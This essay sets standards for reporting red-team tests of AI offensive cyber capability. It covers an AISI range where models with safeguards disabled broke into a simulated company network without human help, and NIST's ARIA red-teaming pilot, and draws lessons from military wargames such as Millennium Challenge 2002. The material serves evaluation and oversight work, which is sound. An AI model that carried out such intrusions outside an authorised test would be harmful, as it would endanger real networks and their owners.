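# Reporting standards for red-team tests of AI offensive capability

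## Red teams, wargames and what their results are

A red team is the people or systems that play the attacker in a test. Armies use red teams to play the enemy in a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and someone rules on what those decisions achieve. Companies hire them to break into their own computer networks and explain how they got in. AI developers adopted the practice in the early 2020s, and AI laboratories, governments and security firms now also publish tests in which an AI system does the attacking. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its counterpart inside the US standards agency NIST, measured how often a Chinese model could turn a software flaw they supplied into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026).

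Most people learn about a red-team test from a one-sentence headline claim about its result. The meaning of that claim depends on how the testers ran the test.

### How the term reached AI

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. Sources differ on where the colour comes from. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) derives it from the Soviet association, while Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, point to the NATO and US map symbols that mark hostile units in red. The job has stayed much the same, with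 members of one's own side acting as the enemy to find weak points in a plan before a real enemy does.

The US National Security Agency brought red teaming to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators simulate attackers against classified systems. NIST defines a red team as a "group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in Al-Azzawi et al.). Such a team has a specific target and tries to gain access it should not have, so its success is fairly easy to recognise.

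The target of red teaming became vaguer in AI. Few people in the AI field knew the term "red teaming" before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In a 2025 blog post, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described a typical session, in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do and then try prompts until it does it.

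Al-Azzawi and colleagues point out that "AI red-teaming" now refers both to attacking an AI system to find its faults and to using an AI system to attack something else, such as a company network. Success means something different in each. When testers coax a chatbot into writing malware, they learn that its defences against misuse are weak. When a model breaks into a network, they learn that the model is a capable attacker or that the network was poorly defended, but the test may not have involved the model's defences against misuse at all. CSET reported that people also often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to find out what it can do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats the search for faults in AI systems as a branch of cyber red-teaming and urges its practitioners to test the ordinary software around a model too.

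An offensive-capability exercise tests how well an AI system, alone or with people, can carry out an attack. In most of the cases that follow, the attack is a cyberattack.

### One exercise from start to finish

The simplest exercise of this kind is a capture-the-flag task, a hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string from a target system. Scoring is trivial because the player either has the string or does not, but a puzzle usually isolates one step of an attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of test networks, argues that a realistic attack is a chain of operations, and that testing whether a model can complete the chain requires more than single puzzles and single bugs. Testers run such tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built as a target for attacks.

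AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first use of Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. The target was the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the attacker to find. The network had automated security controls, but no security staff monitored it or responded to activity on it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

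Three OpenAI models played the attacker: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A language model on its own only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output as the model's next input.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released AI system refuse or block harmful requests. With them in place, a tester could not easily tell whether a model was unable to break in or was refusing to try. AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers a different cyber test, explains that the institute uses deliberately permissive conditions to learn what models can do, including whether someone could misuse them for cyberattacks. Because the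 safeguards were disabled, the result does not describe the product the public uses, which AISI says near the top of its post.

The models worked towards a high-level goal without login credentials, an internet connection or human help. A configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would.

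GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

Those counts depend on a ruling about each run. The adjudicator is the rulebook, umpire, panel or AI judge that decides whether a move or an attack succeeded. Even this clear-cut test required a judgement about how to count the interrupted run. AISI left it out and reported a solve in every completed run, which is 11 of 11. Counting it as a failure would have given 11 of 12. The choice is reasonable, and anyone who knows about the fault can recalculate the result.

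AISI published a blog post and a technical report on 1 December 2026. "In five hours", in the title of Constantin's article, refers to the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as the article explains. Thesis9 also noted a stranger comparison in some of the coverage, between five hours for the model and five months for humans. The five months is the time it took to build the test, not to pass it.

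### What one success or one failure shows

A success shows that an outcome was reachable under the tested conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's first solve showed that a route through Zero Energy existed, though nobody had planted one, and that this model with this harness could find it from that starting point. The other eleven solves are evidence of how often the model succeeds. If the runs were independent, a model that solved the range only three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row about 3 times in 100 (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03), so the true rate on this range is probably higher than three in four.

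A model's success rate on one set of targets could be almost anything on another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the model that solved Zero Energy in each of its completed runs. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, the same model's success rate was 63 percent on challenges graded Easy, 30 percent on Medium, 39 percent on Hard and zero on Elite. The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so even the order of its results did not match the grades. Neither test yields the model's general success rate, because a success rate exists only for a particular set of targets and conditions.

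A live company differs from Zero Energy in ways that could make it harder or easier to attack. It may have staff who notice an intruder and shut it out, and the exercise could not measure whether the models would have gone unnoticed. Its network also tends to be bigger, with cloud systems and real users, which gives an attacker more ways in but also more to navigate.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) or different prompting. The same model had a 17 percent success rate on Irregular's Hard challenges, so it had some offensive capability. Repeated failure is also weak evidence that a model can't succeed. A model that succeeds in one independent attempt in twenty will fail twelve times in a row more often than not (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54),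 but an attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts with it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

A model's failure in a red-team test is some evidence that it lacks the capability being tested. The evidence is stronger when the testers gave the model generous time, good tools and many attempts, which outsiders can judge only if the testers publish those details.

CSET describes the same asymmetry in tests of an AI system's own defences, where red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. It recommends reading a result as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for what the models can do in the setting AISI built. The phrase does not apply to attacks on a defended company, where alert staff could push the success rate well below the rate recorded on the range.

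### Five things a reader needs to know

To interpret the sentence "the model broke in", a reader needs to know the exercise's purpose, rules, resources, access and adjudication.

Purpose is the question the organisers set out to answer. A test without safeguards can show whether a model is able to break into a network, but not whether a customer could get the released product to do it. Rules cover what the players may do and every change to that during play. Such changes made the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 notorious. Resources are what the attacker used or was allowed to use: attempts, hours, money, human help, and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt.

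Access means what each side had and knew at the start. It can change what a test measures. In Zero Energy, one configuration error made a test of breaking in closer to a test of moving around once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. Adjudication means who decided whether the attack succeeded, and by what standard.

These five facts affect how to interpret one another. A cost of fifty dollars for a successful intrusion is more alarming if the attacker started outside the network than if it started inside, and less informative if it comes from the best of twelve runs. A disclosure statement is a short account of all five that a publisher attaches to a headline claim.

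### How widely practice differed in 2024

Early reports of AI red-teaming did not consistently supply this information. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises from public reports and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises were the DEF CON event and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Nearly all of this work treated the AI system as the target, so the survey is better evidence about reporting habits than about AI attackers.

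The purposes of red-teaming exercises ranged from probing specific risks to national security to uncovering any "harmful" behaviour. Feffer and colleagues thought some early efforts called red-teaming were more like open-ended exploration of what a model could do. Instructions also varied. Vague ones left testers without direction, while specific ones steered them towards what the organisers already expected. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a summary of a workshop on the same questions, warns that instructions can have framing and priming effects on testers.

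Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises reportedly included red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release. Testers short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to trigger and left harder ones alone, so a report that omitted the time limit could lead readers to think a risk was absent when no one had examined it.

Most testers used the same kind of interface as a paying developer, but some experts received versions of the model without safety guardrails. Some research papers assumed that a realistic adversary can only type prompts, while others assumed that the adversary can tamper with the training data.

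Adjudication was also shaky, because when people define a risk differently, the number of "successful" attacks depends partly on who is judging. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied a risk of this kind, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt purely with harms on which people agree, such as leaks of private data.

Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers had found, and for one of those, the full set of 38,961 attacks was also published. None of the six came with a full account of its financial cost. Every exercise revealed problems, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that no standard existed for what to report. They asked that reports include at least the resources consumed, success or failure against goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. Later reporting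 standards such as STREAM were meant to address the lack of a standard.

Their evidence came from what companies had chosen to publish, and the companies may well have kept fuller records in private. But the public can't use private records to interpret a result.

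## State which question the exercise could answer

An accurate result can still mislead people who take it as the answer to a question the exercise didn't address. Publishing the exercise's purpose helps prevent this. Military wargames have a longer public record of such misreadings than AI tests do.

### Pacific Vision and the F-35

In 2008 the *West Australian* newspaper reported that Russian Sukhoi fighters had trounced the F-35, an American fighter that Australia was considering, in a classified wargame in Hawaii. Dennis Jensen, a member of parliament and critic of the aircraft, said someone who knew the results had described the F-35s as "clubbed like baby seals". Australian Defence Magazine's *The continuing JSF debate* (2008) recounts that the phrase was at least third-hand when it reached the public.

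The game, Pacific Vision, was mostly about bases and forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACAF’s “Vision” Thing* (2009), US Pacific Air Forces ran it to work out what it would need against a "near-peer competitor", chiefly China. In the first phase, which looked ahead to 2016, a red team played the competitor and two blue teams played the US side. After two days the organisers reset the blue teams, who played again using what they had learned. The officers concluded that American airpower would be sufficient until 2016 if the United States spread its aircraft across bases from Alaska to Australia and made certain investments.

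RAND, whose analysts took part, responded to the press reports on 25 September. Its *Statement Regarding Media Coverage of F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2008) denies that the game attempted "detailed adjudication of air-to-air combat" or compared the fighting qualities of particular aircraft. Without such adjudication, the game could not show whether an F-35 would beat a Sukhoi. The organisers also told the red team to "play dirty", using Chinese weapons and tactics to the full with little regard for training, maintenance or political limits. Those instructions were a sensible way to stress a basing plan, but they would have biased a comparison of aircraft in the red team's favour.

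A set of slides by two RAND analysts, John Stillion and Scott Perdue, added to the confusion. Their verdict on the F-35 was "Can't turn, can't climb, can't run". It applied only to combat within visual range, which most news reports did not make clear, and it rested on public data from the reference publisher Jane's. Australian Defence Magazine places the slides at Pacific Vision, while RAND said it had presented no analysis of the F-35's performance there. The slides made a real argument, which readers could have weighed as a calculation from public figures. Once reporters had merged it with a classified wargame, it looked like a test result. (The F-35 was at the centre of another dispute in 2015, over a leaked account of a real test flight.)

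### RAND's Baltic games

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, RAND ran a series of tabletop games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (February 2016), Shlapak and Johnson reported that Russian forces in the games reached the outskirts of the Estonian capital Tallinn, the Latvian capital Riga, or both, within 36 to 60 hours. Small Wars Journal (2016) carried a news report of this "sobering conclusion". They repeated the figure that April in *Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned: How Russia Defeats NATO* (War on the Rocks, 2016).

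The RAND report lists the conditions. NATO had about a week of warning. About 27 Russian battalions attacked a NATO force that had no main battle tanks in the field. Poland's army stayed home to guard its own territory, an assumption chosen partly to create a limiting case for how much outside help the Baltic states would need. Neither side used nuclear weapons.

The range of 36 to 60 hours is the spread between plays of one scenario, and it reflects the different choices players made. It is not a forecast's margin of error, because it leaves out doubt about the assumptions the plays shared, such as how well Russian units fight. An error in those assumptions would have shifted all the results together, however many times RAND repeated the game.

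In *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East* (2016), Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, accepted that Russia could win such a fight but disputed that it was the right one to study. He saw no reason for Russia to conquer whole countries to demonstrate NATO's weakness when it could seize a few square metres of Estonia and dare the alliance to respond. He also expected that Russia would bring a force several times larger than the one in the game if it planned to fight NATO. The game's force, he noted, was just big enough to conquer the Baltic states on paper and small enough for several American brigades to deter. He warned that planners who see empty NATO squares on a game board will recommend filling them, which would solve the problem in the game but perhaps not the one NATO faces.

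A month later, the RAND team replied in *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) that they had never assumed an invasion was probable, only that it was plausible enough to plan for. They corrected some of Kofman's facts. He had mistaken NATO's week of warning for a limit on Russia's preparations, and had wrongly thought that the games left out the Baltic Sea. They also wrote that when they tested a stronger NATO force, they gave Russia an army 60 to 80 percent larger than in the baseline games, which partly answers Kofman's complaint about the size of the Russian force. The team had told Pentagon and European audiences about the larger army in briefings, but someone who had only the published report could not have known about it.

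Kofman seems right that the games could not show whether Russia would invade, or whether more brigades would deter it. Shlapak and Johnson themselves called the effect on deterrence unclear. The games were much better suited to the narrower question of whether, under their rules, about seven NATO brigades, three of them heavily armoured, would prevent the quick defeat that the existing force suffered. They did, even though the Russian army was larger than in the games with the existing force. That difference worked against Shlapak and Johnson's recommendation, which makes the result more credible. But the report's summary went further and called it an "unambiguous" finding that NATO, as then deployed, could not defend its most exposed members. A tabletop game cannot unambiguously establish a claim about a real war.

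Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 let RAND check some of its wargame assumptions. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) found that Russian forces were worse equipped and less well trained than expected. Supply problems appeared very early, which casts doubt on whether Russia could have advanced rapidly to the Baltic capitals. But Russia had expected Ukraine to collapse and had not prepared for determined resistance, whereas the games assumed serious preparation for a war with NATO. The Baltic defenders in the games were also heavily outnumbered. The war in Ukraine therefore casts doubt on some of the assumptions behind the 36-to-60-hour figure, but it doesn't show what would have happened in the Baltics. Gentile and colleagues advise wargamers to explain to their audiences why they made each assumption and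 how it matters.

### The *Die Welt* game

In December 2025 the German newspaper *Die Welt* ran a wargame with the German Wargaming Center, part of the armed forces' university in Hamburg. Sixteen former senior officials, lawmakers and security experts played out a crisis set in October 2026. In the game, according to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* (2026), Russia used a claimed humanitarian emergency in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, as a pretext to seize the Lithuanian city of Marijampolė. The United States declined to invoke Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause. Germany was indecisive, and Poland mobilised but did not cross the border. A German brigade already in Lithuania did not intervene, partly because Russian drones had mined the roads out of its base.

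When the wargame's result became public in February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russia had destroyed NATO's credibility and established domination over the Baltics within "a couple of days", with an initial force of about 15,000 troops. LRT's *German wargaming ignores Baltic forces, sees Russia seize Suwalki Gap* (2026) puts the force at 12,000.

Baltic officials objected that the game had left them out. Lithuania's armed forces said they had more than 20,000 active personnel and over twice as many reservists, who would start fighting whatever other countries decided. Estonia's ambassador to the United Kingdom, Sven Sakkov, called many such scenarios "frankly, insulting" to frontline countries. Gintaras Bagdonas, a retired Lithuanian colonel, called the scenario nonsense and said he did not know the game's objectives.

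Carolina Drüten, a *Die Welt* correspondent who was involved in the game, wrote on X on 8 February, two days after Sakkov's comment, that its purpose was to examine German decision-making if NATO were politically paralysed. She added that it was not meant to assess whether Lithuania would fight or to simulate NATO's full military response. She did not use the word "prediction", but her account rules out reading the game as a forecast of a war in Lithuania. Alexander Gabuev, who played Vladimir Putin, also described it as a test of Germany's response and said that European countries would have reacted more quickly in reality.

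According to Drüten, NATO's paralysis was an assumption of the game, so the organisers cannot also have discovered it by playing. They could discover how people with experience of German government behaved in that situation. Even Gabuev's conclusion that Germany's reaction would not be enough to defend the alliance goes beyond the design, because whether it was enough depends on what Lithuania and Poland would have done.

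According to LRT, *Die Welt* also wanted the published game to start a debate about whether Germany and Europe were ready for war. That is a legitimate aim, but it gave the newspaper an incentive to choose a dramatic scenario, and readers should know about it when they judge the result.

### A ladder of claims

People can overread AI exercises in the same way, by assuming that what happened in a test would also happen outside it. The possible claims range from weaker to stronger, and each stronger claim needs evidence that the one before it did not. The table sets out these claims for Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in AISI's tests.

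| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It happened once | A full record of one run and a check that it met the standard for success | GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy. |
| It happens at a given rate under these conditions | Every attempt, failures included, under stable conditions | It succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with its safeguards disabled and more internal access than planned. |
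| It happens more than with a comparison system | Both systems on the same targets, with the same access, resources and scoring | It succeeded in every run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. |
| It would happen in the world | Evidence from outside the exercise about real attackers, targets and defenders | It could do the same to a defended company. (The test cannot support this.) |

A single successful run is enough to show that an attack can work, if others can check it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, from the newsletter tairc, calls a screenshot of a harmful answer weak evidence because it may omit earlier turns, the system's configuration or retries that changed the outcome. If the run is properly recorded, one success can justify repairing a weakness, even if the attack rarely works.

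Estimating a success rate takes more runs than people tend to expect. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve straight successes suggest only that its true rate on Zero Energy is above about three in four. By the same kind of calculation, testers would need about 59 straight successes to show that a rate is above 95 percent (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Testers should also decide in advance when to stop, because a team that stops as soon as its results look good will overstate the rate. Further runs on one range improve the estimate only for that range, just as replaying RAND's scenario could not correct its assumptions.

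In a comparison, the choice of baseline matters as much as matching the conditions. Showing that a new model beats its predecessor is useful for tracking progress, but it does not show how much the new model would help a criminal who already has good hacking tools. To learn that, testers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. The difference between the groups is called uplift, and standards for measuring it are still forming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft only in November. If testers cannot match the conditions, they should say which side the mismatch favours, because this can greatly change how a comparison is read, as with RAND's larger Russian army.

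Runs on a range, however many, cannot establish the highest claim because it depends on things the range leaves out, including how often criminals would choose this kind of attack and how quickly real defenders would notice it. tairc suggests field studies and analysis of actual incidents for questions about frequency and consequences. Testing an attacking AI system on live networks, with the owners' consent and their security staff at work, would also help.

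People can sometimes act before they have that evidence. Mueller and colleagues defended their recommendations by arguing that a Russian seizure of the Baltic states would be so damaging that even a low probability justified precautions. A laboratory could likewise delay a model's release after a few successful attacks on a range because the possible harm is severe, without claiming that the harm is likely.

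### Writing the purpose down first

NIST's pilot of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA, shows how to separate such questions before testing starts. The pilot treated AI applications as targets, not attackers, but testers of offensive capability could copy its design. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, divided the work into three kinds of testing and wrote down the questions for each:

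- Model testing: do the application and its safeguards perform as claimed?
- Red-teaming: how many forbidden outputs can people produce, and under what conditions do the safeguards fail or hold?
- Field testing: how often does ordinary use expose people to information with good or bad effects, and what do they intend to do afterwards?

The plan dates from mid-2024, and 51 red teamers took part between December 2024 and January 2025, according to tairc. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST used harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. In one scenario, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing anything after a chosen episode, as a proxy for guarding hazardous information.

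NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* set out an example question for each of three kinds of testing, so the red teamers could see which one was theirs. All three used the same scenario, but different instructions made each a different test. Model testers used a short fixed list of prompts about the series *Friends*, red teamers had orders to "break" the application's rules, and field testers tried to learn about a series without reading spoilers.

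The full pilot report, NIST (2025), gives example scores for three applications. They run up to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so the scores are best compared within each application's row. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts and best with ordinary users. The TV guide scored worse with ordinary users than under deliberate attack, so a red-team score was not a reliable upper limit on the score from ordinary use. Some of the differences may come from the scoring, because each kind of testing combined a different set of ratings and questionnaire answers.

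In these examples, each application's overall score equals the highest of its three scores. A report that quoted only the overall scores would give a red-team result for the travel planner, a field result for the TV guide and a model-testing result for the meal planner.

The pilot fixed its questions before testing, but NIST decided only afterwards which ratings would count towards the quality it was measuring. Such choices can change a result substantially. Of the report's uncalibrated ratings of whether an application had broken its rules, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 334 gave no verdict. Violations therefore make up 19 percent of all the ratings, or 29 percent of those with a verdict. NIST says that future evaluations can decide at the design stage which ratings match which qualities, and in September 2026 it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

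ARIA also barred companies from advertising that they had taken part or making claims about performance. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the programme is not a certification scheme, and the ban made it harder for a company to present it as one. Few AI laboratories would accept such a ban on results from their own tests, but they could adopt the earlier step of publishing a test's purpose before they know the outcome.

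A useful statement of purpose can be two or three sentences long. tairc recommends starting with the decision that the evidence should inform. The statement should then give the question and list related questions that the exercise cannot answer. For a test like Zero Energy, the question might be whether a model without safeguards or human help can reach a set goal on a company network that no security staff are watching. The statement would add that the test cannot show whether customers could make the released product do this, or whether alert staff would stop it. If a configuration error gives the model extra access, the testers should publish the changed question beside the original.

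The timing of a statement of purpose matters too. Drüten's explanation may describe what the organisers of the *Die Welt* game intended, but it appeared after the criticism, so outsiders could not easily tell it from an excuse. Organisers of a classified exercise can often publish its purpose even if they must withhold the results, and a published purpose would also help if the results leaked.

Testers can still explore when an exercise has a fixed purpose. If a red team testing one safeguard finds an unrelated weakness, it can report the finding as a single occurrence, then design a new test to measure how often it happens.

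## Disclose the rules and every change made to them

Organisers can publish a clear purpose and then defeat it by changing the rules during play. After the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the red-team commander told a newspaper that the organisers had scripted the result. Documents from both sides are now public, so outsiders can work out how each change affected what the exercise could show.

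### What the exercise was meant to test

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which worked on getting the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight together, ran the Millennium Challenge exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million over two years and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine live-force sites. Those figures come from the Army Times story that started the dispute, quoted at length in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

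In U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the stated aim is to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. Three ideas supported it:

- Effects-based operations: combining military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure to change an enemy's behaviour.
- Operational net assessment: studying an enemy's politics, economy and society as well as its forces, so that commanders could predict its reactions.
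- A standing joint force headquarters: a team of 55 specialists, ready to join whichever headquarters took charge in a crisis.

General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the experiment to affect doctrine, training and organisation "like nothing else we've ever done" (Nextgov, *Assessing the challenge*, 2002).

The scenario was set in 2007. Blue played the US forces, and Red, led by the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, played a rogue commander in a Middle Eastern country. Six days before the exercise began, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that it was "free play" and that Red could win. In free play, as Slate puts it, "anything goes", whereas many wargames are scripted and require officers on both sides to make certain moves.

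### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved more ships into the Gulf, Van Riper concluded that it was about to attack and struck first. Nineteen ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. In earlier press accounts, the number was sixteen.

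Van Riper's memo of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), compares two rulings. One was by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare, who judged the damage from the hits that the simulation recorded. The other was by the exercise's control group, which had the final say and accepted only four sinkings, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The other ships went back into play. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a similar case in a game before the Battle of Midway, when umpires cancelled the sinking of Japanese carriers and returned them to play.

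The exercise's artificial conditions also affected the original sinkings, as Kernan explained at a press briefing on 17 September, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships had to keep to fixed training lanes, and the simulation moved the computer-generated fleet to match them. This put the fleet just off the enemy's shore, when the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

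Van Riper's memo deals with part of this problem. The simulation had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, so the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. That check was useful, but it did not correct for the fleet's position or the other missing defences, so the strike is poor evidence of how many ships a real enemy would sink.

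The strike was better evidence about operational net assessment. Major General Dean Cash, whose directorate designed the experiment, could see both sides' moves and knew the strike was coming. Blue's staff did not know, although net assessment was supposed to warn them. "Well, obviously, it failed," Cash said of net assessment at the same briefing. The fleet's misplacement does little to explain this failure, because Blue could have noticed Red's preparations wherever the ships were.

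### From free play to a script

Van Riper's memo is close to a log of rule changes. For most changes, he recorded the reason officials gave and judged how badly the change would affect an assessment of the concepts. The table lists some of the most important changes.

| When | Ruling | Reason officials gave | Effect, in Van Riper's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | Red may not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not adjust its plans in the gap before play began | Moderate |
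| At the start | Red may not begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. | Too few staff to run the game at night | Significant |
| 29 July | The exercise director takes over Red's orders | Blue was not ready for landings that real troops had to carry out | Very significant |
| 29 July and 1 August | Red may not use chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
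| 5 August | Red's troops on two of four islands must surrender | Blue lacked the strength to attack all four | Moderate |

The most important ruling was the director's takeover, in which Brigadier General Jim Smith began sending instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, a retired colonel who worked for Smith in real life. In one set of messages, Smith told Red's air-defence units to turn on their radars so that Blue could find and strike them. If that did not clear a path, the organisers would switch the remaining units off. Later, when Blue could not find Red's commander, the organisers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August.

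Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander but continued as an adviser, so two conflicting accounts of what he did are both partly true. Some reporters said he resigned from the exercise, while General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said at a briefing on 20 August that he had stayed to the end (the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002)).

Pace also said he believed the exercise "was not rigged", and in September Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. But in its final report the command conceded that Red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

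Even a careful journalist can leave out the conditions attached to a rule. Jones writes that after the restart Red could not start combat but US forces could. In the memo, that rule applies only to ground forces during the night shift, when neither side was supposed to fight in earnest.

### The command's reasons

Kernan said in his defence that real forces were taking part and he could not keep them waiting. He had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole exercise, partly because the services needed the same equipment for operations after the September 11 attacks. If Red had contaminated a landing zone with nerve agent, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the organisers had no time to wait and few other places to train.

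Pace made the simplest case for refloating the fleet. If an enemy killed him on the first day, he would sit idle for the next thirteen, but reviving him would give the organisers thirteen more days of experiment. Even Zenko (2015), whose *Millennium Challenge* calls the exercise "corrupted" in its subtitle, accepts a similar argument. Zenko told Jones that about a fifth of the participants were in live exercises, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the fleet.

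This justifies the restart, but it doesn't explain why the organisers refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. Officials gave three different reasons. On 29 July the director told Van Riper that using them did not suit the character he was playing. On 1 August the organisers refused a second request because Blue's response would have involved information classified above the exercise's level. On 20 August Pace told reporters that the target was a live unit whose training would have been interrupted. All three may be true. If the organisers had recorded their reasons when they made each ruling and published them, readers would know which one led to the refusal.

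Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who served on a separate red team that supported the exercise, blame its design. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, they argue that nobody should combine a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, because the needs of each will spoil the others. They also report that the organisers restored the fleet several times, taking capabilities away from Red each time, and that the control group broke its promise to Red that the analysis would cover the earlier runs. The broken promise seems worse than the restarts, because a restarted game can still produce evidence if the organisers keep the first result and report it.

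### The restart and the claim of validation

The restart was defensible. The later claim that the exercise had validated the concepts was not.

A scripted enemy is good enough for some questions. Kernan described a raid that the organisers had forced on Blue's commander at short notice. He cared less about whether the commander won than about how quickly the commander could gather intelligence, make a decision and pass on a plan. The exercise could also show whether distant headquarters could plan together over a shared network. But it could not show that rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy who was free to resist them, because Blue did not face such an enemy from 29 July onward.

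According to Anderson and Dilegge, the command's deputy commander soon said that the exercise had validated the concepts, which drove Van Riper to go public. The trade association AFCEA told its readers that the exercise had "tested and validated" new concepts. In remarks that Slate reprinted, one retired colonel liked the ideas but objected to the suggestion that "we've validated them, and now it's time to pay for them".

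By September Kernan was more careful. He put forward only two of the four main concepts, said that effects-based operations and net assessment needed more work, and regretted having used the words "free play". But the command's plan had made it easy to claim success from the start, because it defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejection as a possible result.

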